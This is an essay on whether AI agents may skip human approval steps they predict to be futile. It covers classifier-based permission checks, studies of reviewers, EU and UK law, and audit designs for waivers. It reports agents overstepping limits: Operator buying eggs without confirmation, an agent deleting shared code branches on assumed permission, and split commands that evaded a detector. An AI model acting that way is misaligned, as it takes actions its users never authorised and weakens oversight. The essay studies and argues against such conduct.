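An agent that predicted every tester would approve the dangerous command would be right for about 86% of testers, and for about 95% of those who had already answered 50 prompts. Even a perfect forecaster, which would also have identified the 143 testers who refused, would have predicted approval for 910 dangerous commands.

Verdict futility therefore held for most of these reviews, but this was not evidence that the commands were safe. The forecast also became more accurate as the reviewers paid less attention, which is a version of Lord Justice Bingham's worry about closed minds.

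The forecast shows that the review is weak, and a weak review may not be worth its cost. Suppose one supplier payment in 500 is wrong and each wrong payment loses $50,000. By the value-of-review formula, a reviewer who catches every wrong payment saves an average of $100 per review. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them saves $13.60, less than the $20 the review costs.

On those figures the manufacturer would be right to stop paying for the review, but its payments would still not be safe. It loses an average of $100 per payment if nobody checks. A check that caught 89% of the wrong payments would save an average of $89 per payment, so the manufacturer would gain much more from a better check than from dropping the bad one.

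### Replacing the reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the human reviewer with a classifier as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. By November, interactive sessions started in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

A separate AI model, the classifier, compares what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do. It doesn't read the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't argue for its action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the tool goes back to asking a person to approve actions.

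The agent running a command therefore never decides whether the command needs a review. Anthropic moved the check from the user to a classifier, but users can switch back to approving actions themselves, and a person takes over when the classifier repeatedly blocks commands. Citing the tester study to argue that agents should skip reviews they predict to be futile would reverse the lesson Anthropic drew from it.

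A separate model may still share the agent's blind spots, as the models in *Verification Mirage* did when they accepted their own wrong answers. The tester study can't settle this, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands instead of letting the agent choose them. A smaller test in March 2026, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more informative. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. An employee had refused each action during the session, or someone had flagged it later.

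The classifier missed 17% of the test cases, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. We also can't tell from this test whether people would have done better, because people had already caught some of the cases in it. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a finance manager might write "let's get everyone paid before the holiday", and an automated check might count that as approval for a particular transfer.

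The person who gave the instruction has an advantage here, because they know what they meant by it. The classifier couldn't learn what this user had agreed to from more data about which commands are dangerous. Pochampally described the same difference between missing a fact and missing permission, and asking the user is the most direct way to find out what they permit.

Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action. When it made the classifier the default five months later, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto describes checking each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the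 agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. The article is a marketing piece about satisfied customers, so it can't show how common such checking is.

### Experts who review a machine's work

People approving commands in a coding tool may be unusually inattentive, but research on other reviewers is often discouraging too. Many show automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

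Green (2021) wrote the best-known critique of relying on such reviewers, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect. For instance, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' advice on whether to release defendants before trial, but typically in ways that made decisions worse.

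Green argues that a weak review can be worse than useless because it reassures the public that a faulty algorithm is safe and shifts the blame for errors from the managers who chose the algorithm to front-line staff who have little power over it. In the case of Eric Loomis, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

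Green explicitly rejects simply abandoning human oversight and leaving governments to rely on the algorithm alone, so his critique does not support an agent that skips futile reviews. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before they start. Under that approach, a review that catches nothing is a reason against using the system, whereas under the futility argument it is a reason to give the system more freedom.

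In an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. They also gave the teachers a list of which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had.

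When the proposed mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they believed the proposal came from an AI. When it was too high, the AI label made no detectable difference. So the teachers deferred more to the AI when its mark was harsh, but not in general. Teachers who saw the AI as competent were more likely to leave the low mark unchanged.

Review still removed roughly half of the error, whether the harsh mark came from a colleague or an AI. A teacher who left the mark unchanged would have been 3 points off, while the average teacher ended up about 1.4 points off with a colleague's mark and 1.6 with an AI's. It is less encouraging that so much error remained when the correct answer was on the page. Mistakes in a real exam would rarely be so easy to find, although teachers might also take more care over a real student.

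Lapses in human review do the most harm when the AI is least reliable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. But according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), much of the research on oversight uses artificial tasks like this one, which may not show how people behave when they are responsible for real decisions.

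In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the child. The staff decided which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which created one of the rare field tests of human review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores the staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

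The tool flagged the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15% of the second.

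These workers did what Green says reviewers usually can't, although they still went along with most of the mistaken flags. Most of the scoring errors were small, and the "correct" score was only what the tool should have displayed, so it didn't prove what was happening to the child. The visits are better evidence because they suggest that staff had often found families in need whom the tool had underrated.

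### What reviewers need

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the hotline workers' success partly to their working conditions. Staff could hear the caller's account and open the underlying records, and they had time to do both. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived and were free to disagree with it. The researchers could not vary these conditions to find out which mattered most, but newer studies of people who supervise AI agents offer some evidence on this.

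Reviewers first need a manageable number of decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an agent that asks its user to approve five risky actions with one that asks about hundreds of mostly harmless ones. By the three-hundredth request, the user is likely to approve a malicious action out of habit, so asking more often can make people less safe. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this argument.

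But asking people to review fewer actions doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When an automated check handled the routine actions and people saw only ten prompts, they blocked 53.9%. Fewer prompts may not have helped because even 18 are too few to tire anyone.

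A third group in the experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved 133 of 199. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who approved everything individually, yet felt no less in control. A requirement to ask can therefore make people feel in control without protecting them much.

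Even so, Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Unrequested actions were also common there, which may have kept people alert. The prompts probably helped too, because each one explained in plain language what the action would do and which data, person or sum of money it involved.

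Approval prompts in coding tools often don't explain what a command will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed the command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. These reports leave out cases where review prevented damage, so they can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

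Seeing the right information seems to help reviewers more than being careful in general. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. But developers who inspected line-by-line displays of the agent's changes were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action this way, including reading secret files. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey can't show that the displays made them more careful.

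The manufacturer could apply this easily. If the first line of the payment file had shown that the supplier's bank details changed a week earlier, the reviewer in the fraud example would have had a reason to call and check.

Warning reviewers that AI makes mistakes is a less certain remedy. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. But people who say they noticed errors may not have corrected them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve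 more actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, which at least gives them practice at finding mistakes.

People also need time to use the information. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on time pressure as well as on trust and the stakes. The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

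A long wait before a decision doesn't mean anyone spent the time reviewing. Yu and colleagues found that code reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, even though they wrote fewer comments. The researchers think the code was mostly waiting in a queue. A finance department could also hold every payment until five o'clock and still review each one for only a few seconds.

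Finally, a reviewer who finds a mistake must have the authority to act on it. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

Reviewers can also be reluctant to use their formal authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding a system should not damage a reviewer's career, but it easily can if managers judge staff by how many cases they clear. The manufacturer's reviewer may be allowed to hold any payment, but will rarely do so if each hold means explaining to the finance director why the company lost an early-payment discount.

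## What do AI laws and developers' rules allow?

The manufacturer can usually abolish its sign-off if it decides the step isn't worth the cost. European rules on AI and data protection don't require a person to approve an ordinary payment to another company. They are stricter when an AI system helps decide something important about a person, such as whether they get a loan, a job or a welfare benefit.

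### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Many of these serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. Suppose a benefits office buys a system that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The office must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

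Article 14 doesn't require someone to approve every claim. Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the provider and the office could arrange for staff to check only some claims and use a forecast to choose which. But people make that choice when they design the system and put it into service, and nothing in the article lets the system drop a check because it predicts that staff will agree.

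The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the second person nearly always agreed with the first, an operator could call the second check futile, but would still have to carry it out. The only exception is for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law, but not the operator, may set the two-person rule aside as disproportionate.

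### The exemption for systems that make no difference

Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system with an Annex III purpose is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 53*, explains that a system without this material influence has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making".

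The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that only sorts incoming benefit claims by type could qualify, but software that profiles people, for example by using their personal data to predict their behavior, never can.

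The exemption resembles the English no-difference test, but it works in advance and covers far more decisions at once:

| | English no-difference test | Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|
| What supposedly makes no difference | A public body's legal error | The AI system |
| When someone judges this | After the public body's decision | Before the system goes on the market or into use |
| Who judges it | A judge | The system's provider |
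| How much it covers | One decision | Every decision in which the system will be used |
| Who can check | A higher court | A national regulator |

The provider judges its own product and saves money if it finds it harmless, so it has a conflict of interest much like the supplier agent's. The Act limits this by requiring the provider to document its assessment before the system goes on the market and to show it to a national authority on request. The 2024 text also required the provider to register the system in an EU database. A regulator that disagrees with the assessment can treat the system as high-risk, and a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules can be fined.

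Article 6(3) exempts a system because the AI makes no difference to the outcome, so it does not support the argument that a review is futile because the human reviewer makes no difference. If the benefits office's staff accept every recommendation, the AI is in effect settling every claim. The office's evidence that the review is useless is therefore also evidence that the system influences the outcome.

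According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI state that human involvement can't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, which depends on the system's intended purpose. But the nature and degree of that involvement can support an argument that the system does only limited or preparatory work. A caseworker who examines each claim independently would strengthen that argument more than one who accepts whatever the system recommends.

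As of December 2026, the benefits office doesn't yet have to follow Article 14. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties that would have applied from August 2. Garrigues, another law firm, says those duties will now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

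### When a review counts as no review

The office already has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist that a human intervene.

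Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators finalized in 2018, a company can't stop a decision from being "solely" automated just by paying someone to click "approve". If staff routinely apply a computer's profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, the review has to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

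The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The EU's highest court went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and it declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it hadn't made a decision about her, since the bank had refused the loan.

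The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that borrowers would otherwise lose their protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had only prepared the decision, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

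The judges considered how strongly the score determined the bank's answer, which is close to verdict futility, rather than whether the refusals were correct. This creates a dilemma for a company that wants to drop a review. Suppose a lender's staff have looked at 10,000 refusals recommended by its software and confirmed every one. The lender could use this record to argue that the review is a waste of time, but a rejected borrower could use it to argue that no person had ever really decided.

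The record alone wouldn't prove the borrower right. If the staff read each file and formed their own view, they may have agreed every time because the recommendations were good (merits futility). The *SCHUFA* judgment also gives no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes "strong". A court would need to know what the staff looked at and whether they could have decided differently.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

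Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the part on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can specify by regulation that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful. A company can't settle the question by describing its own review as meaningful.

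In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what such involvement requires. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. The finance reviewer who may hold a payment but has four seconds to look at it would fail that last condition.

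Since February 2026, companies in Britain have been able to make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though stricter rules apply if they use sensitive information such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

This gives advance permission to leave out a human step for whole classes of decisions. But the permission comes from Parliament, and the person affected can ask for a human afterward. These safeguards have no exception for a company that expects its employee to reach the same answer as the software. A borrower who is refused a loan can still have a person review the decision, even if the lender's model estimates a 99% chance that the review would change nothing.

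For many routine decisions, this seems better than reviewing everything. Borrowers who accept the result don't have to wait for a reviewer, and those who think the lender made a mistake can point it out. It works less well for people who don't realize something went wrong, or who can't wait for a correction. It also can't replace a check on an irreversible action.

Britain is also seeking an international agreement on human control of AI, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". One of its four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". This is a proposal, not a law, and doesn't address whether a company may drop a particular approval step. However, people can hardly step in before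 a payment if the agent doesn't tell them about it.

### What developers tell their models

The manufacturer can't rely on any of these laws to make its agent wait for a sign-off, so it has to depend on its own software controls and the agent's behavior. The company that trained the underlying model partly shapes that behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the standards they want their models to follow.

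*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules and treats excessive caution as a real drawback. Under the constitution, Claude should act on the "most plausible interpretation" of what its principals want. Principals are those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as the company using it.

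This allows an agent to use forecasts to fill gaps. An agent that stopped to ask about every gap would not be much use. For example, if an invoice doesn't state which department ordered the goods, the supplier agent can look at earlier orders, predict which department the finance team would choose and enter it.

A required sign-off is part of the instructions, not a gap in them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other values, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. Such a model might be just as confident as a sound one.

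A reviewer who can stop an agent's transfer fits Anthropic's description of oversight fairly well. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues describe oversight as appropriately authorized people "acting as a check on AI systems", and their example is telling a system to stop an action. However, the constitution is mainly concerned with people's ability to correct dangerous AI, a more serious matter than a late invoice, and it would be a stretch to treat every box on a company's form as part of that.

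Even if the sign-off didn't count as oversight in this sense, it would still be an instruction from the company. The constitution tells Claude to respect a company's right to make reasonable decisions about its product without having to justify them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should still try to do it the user's way. Likewise, the supplier agent could tell the finance director that the sign-off wastes everyone's time and then keep waiting for it.

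The constitution also lists a confirmation step that takes time among the obstacles Claude may meet during long tasks, and warns Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply. Claude should look for ways to reduce the effects of the delay, such as putting the question to a person and continuing with other work. The supplier agent could message the reviewer about the expiring discount and prepare the next invoices until five.

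OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, says models increasingly need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text about users who might change their minds if they thought for longer, such as someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but a guess about what the user would eventually conclude doesn't count as "a decision the user has already made".

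The passage is about helping people to reflect, but its reasoning also applies to approvals in a finance department, because the supplier agent, too, can only predict at two o'clock what the reviewer will decide at five. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Under that instruction, an agent that isn't allowed to release a payment shouldn't ask another agent to release it.

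People can still relax some defaults. For instance, the Model Spec's guidance on controlling and communicating side effects is now a "user-level" principle, which a user can explicitly override. Predicting that the user would be willing to override it isn't the same as receiving an explicit instruction.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers that would be obvious anyway, so they teach little about difficult cases. The supplier agent's original case is easy, since the company plainly requires a sign-off. It becomes harder if the director has exempted "routine payments" without defining them, and a familiar supplier adds a freight surcharge. The agent then has to predict what the director meant before it knows whether the check applies. Both developers would let it interpret the instruction, but its interpretation could quietly remove a check the director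 wanted to keep. It is safer for the agent to ask the director, at least about the first surcharge.

### Going ahead without approval

These documents describe how developers intend agents to behave, but agents don't always behave that way. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through his Instacart account for about $31, including fees, without asking him first. OpenAI had designed it to get the user's confirmation before buying anything, and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

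In its safety report for Operator's launch that January, OpenAI had already reported that the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have. Operator may simply have failed to recognize that it had to ask, so the purchase doesn't show that it predicted Fowler's approval.

Anthropic has described a case closer to assumed approval. When it introduced its permission classifier in March 2026, it disclosed an incident from its internal log in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Anthropic attributed this to the model being overeager and taking initiative the user hadn't intended. Developers often want an agent to act on its best guess of what an instruction covers, but here the agent also relied on that guess as permission to delete other people's work.

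## Under what conditions could an oversight step be dropped?

The manufacturer may tell its agent that some payments no longer need a sign-off. If it does this because it believes the reviews change nothing, it needs evidence for that, and it can't collect new evidence once the reviews stop.

### What nobody learns from a skipped review

Suppose the agent labels 95% of payments safe and the company lets it skip the review for those. Out of 100,000 payments, reviewers will examine only the 5,000 doubtful ones. The company will still learn of some mistakes, because a supplier whose money went to a fraudster will eventually ask where it is. But a supplier that was paid twice may keep quiet. The company will know of few errors among the "safe" payments, partly because nobody checked them.

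This is an example of the selective-labels problem, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Past cases therefore can't directly show what would have happened if an algorithm had released the people judges kept in jail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known about a similar bias, which arises when only selected patients get the test that settles a diagnosis.

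Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. They start with the people a lenient judge released and remove those the algorithm ranks as riskiest, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They can then compare how many people in each group missed court. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, also used differences between New York City bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes, which made their algorithms' predictions more accurate.

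The manufacturer can't do this if one agent applies the same forecast to every payment, because it has no stricter reviewer to compare with. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain that standard statistical corrections often fail too, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The company can make that true by sending some "safe" payments to a reviewer at random.

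Insurers face almost the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. They usually pick the claims that their model rates as most suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found in simulations that an insurer doing this might never learn the true pattern of fraud. The insurer did learn it when it chose claims at random, as long as every claim could be picked and suspicious ones were more likely to be. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) reports a similar result for a program that decides which calls an AI agent can skip. The program's predictions improved on average when the researchers randomly overrode some of the skips, although the results varied a lot and did not count the cost of the extra calls.

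### How many audits are enough

An audit sample is a set of cases that the company picks at random for full review, even though it expects the reviews to change nothing. Suppose a review would overturn a fraction p of the payments that the agent calls safe. The chance that n random audits overturn none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper limit on the overturn rate after n audits that overturn nothing. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect.

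A $20 review that protects against a $50,000 loss breaks even at an overturn rate of 0.04%. To show that the rate is lower than that, the company needs about 7,500 clean audits. Smaller payments need far fewer:

| Loss from a wrong payment | Break-even overturn rate | Clean audits needed | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10% | 30 | $600 |
| $2,000 | 1% | 300 | $6,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 | $150,000 |

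Whatever each review costs, the audits together cost about three times as much as one wrong payment, because a cheaper review has a lower break-even rate and so requires more audits. A company that makes 100,000 large payments a year could quickly recover the $150,000 spent on audits by dropping most of its reviews. A company that makes 500 a month would have to review every payment for 15 months before it could drop any reviews.

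A sample of 7,500 is large enough to detect a bad forecaster. If one in 1,000 of the payments it classifies as safe is wrong, thorough auditors would find no errors in only about one in 1,800 such samples. If only one in 50,000 is wrong, they would find no errors about 86% of the time. A single overturned payment needn't rule out a waiver, but it raises the number of audits needed to about 11,900.

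These audits count only the mistakes that reviewers notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of wrong payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, then the true error rate could be as high as about 0.29% even after 7,500 clean audits. The company could still be losing an average of $147 per payment. Auditors therefore need to do more than a routine sign-off, for example by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract. The company can also plant fake wrong payments in the sample to measure how many the auditors catch.

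The company should count corrections too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after fixing its date range or the customer it applies to. The approval rate is 100%, but an agent working alone would keep making the same mistakes.

A common rule lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They would require 59 in a row for actions where a 5% failure rate is tolerable, and would restart the count after every rejection. But an agent that keeps trying will eventually get 59 in a row by luck. By Taneja and Weber's own figures, an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time will do so after an average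 of 392 approvals. Fixing the number of audits in advance and counting every failure would avoid this problem.

The company can also keep adjusting how much it reviews. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every decision with a confidence score below a threshold to an auditor and spot-checks a random few of the rest. Suppose the company wants at most 10% of its wrong payments to escape review, and it spot-checks 1% of the confident ones. Each error found in a mandatory review lowers the threshold slightly. Each error found in a spot-check raises it 890 times as much, because about a hundred similar errors probably went unseen.

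Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of errors escaping review approaches the target even if the confidence scores are worthless, and in tests on real data their methods mostly came close to it. But the proof assumes that auditors are always right, and it is less useful when errors are rare. With 1% spot-checks, the company would need at least 2,000 wrong payments before the proof could guarantee a result within 5 percentage points of the target, which means at least a million payments if one in 500 is wrong. Another version of the method, which limits unreviewed errors as a share of all payments, suits rare errors better.

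### When old audits stop counting

The 7,500 audits cover one agent handling one mix of payments. If the developer updates the model, the new version may make different mistakes, so the company can't assume the old limit still holds. A new version can arrive within weeks. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of its coding tool with OpenAI's, using versions from mid-July. Anthropic noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer the week before, which could change the results.

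The company can reuse its past audits by running the new model on invoices that people have already audited and seeing whether its forecasts differ. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, includes repeat tests of this kind and automatically removes an agent's autonomy if they go badly, for instance after a model upgrade. Old invoices can't test the agent on new kinds of case, though. If the company starts buying from overseas suppliers, for example, it has no audits of foreign bank details to use.

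The waiver may also change people's behavior. Once a fraudster learns that nobody reviews payments under $200 to familiar suppliers, those payments become a better target than they were during the audits.

### The terms of a waiver

If the audits come back clean, the company might consider a waiver, which would allow the agent to skip the sign-off for certain payments. The finance director should grant the waiver, not the agent, because a good record shows that the agent is reliable but doesn't give it authority. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), another proposal for supervising agents, also separates reliability from authority by recording an explicit human authorization in addition to the agent's correction rate. US federal agencies have a similar arrangement for AI that affects people's rights or safety. According to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*,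 an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if following it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* adds that agencies must publish their waivers and the reasons for them.

Requiring a person to grant the waiver doesn't guarantee that they will do it carefully. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding tool had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to let it run anything. The users had the authority to write them, but they were also the people the prompts interrupted. A finance director who doesn't handle the daily queue has less reason to be impatient.

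The waiver should cover a defined class of actions that are easy to reverse and whose errors cause small losses. In the table of audits, 30 clean audits are enough when an error would lose $200. A good record also can't make an irreversible action reversible, so Taneja and Weber's software never lets an agent earn the right to do things like delete a repository unsupervised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes case studies for Singapore's guidance on AI agents in which organizations sort actions by severity, reversibility and how feasible oversight is, and don't let the agent take the most serious ones at all.

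But an agent can do something serious through many small steps. Fifty-one payments of $199 come to more than $10,000, so a waiver for small payments also needs a limit on their total. In Taneja and Weber's tests, the software detected a command that downloaded a program and ran it immediately, but missed all three cases that split this into separate commands.

The forecast should come from something other than the agent that prepared the payment, because a tampered file that misleads the agent about the payment can also mislead it about the forecast. A simple rule could replace a second AI model. For example, a rule that exempts a payment only if the supplier's bank details haven't changed for a year would have sent the fraudster's invoice to a reviewer. Real independence is expensive and hard to prove. Random audits can partly replace it, since a poor forecast under Gibbs and colleagues'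 method leads to more reviews rather than more missed errors, but only if the auditors check something that the agent didn't. The audits should continue for as long as the waiver does, and the company should draw the sample after the agent has made its forecasts, so that the agent can't treat audited payments differently.

Every skipped review should appear in a log that the reviewer can see. No reviewer will read all 95,000 entries, but a short daily list of the largest and most unusual payments would let the reviewer object while the bank can still recall the money. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyzes 695 incidents and concludes that what users could see, stop and undo depended on both the model and how the agent was set up.

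The waiver should also expire, at the latest when the model changes. Annual renewal can easily become a formality, because a year without known errors may only mean that nobody looked for them. So the director should have to see new audit results before renewing the waiver.

Finally, people affected by a decision should still be able to ask for a review, as borrowers in Britain can. This right matters most when the decision is about a person, but it can't replace the other conditions, because people can't challenge what they don't notice.

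### A file edit and a welfare claim

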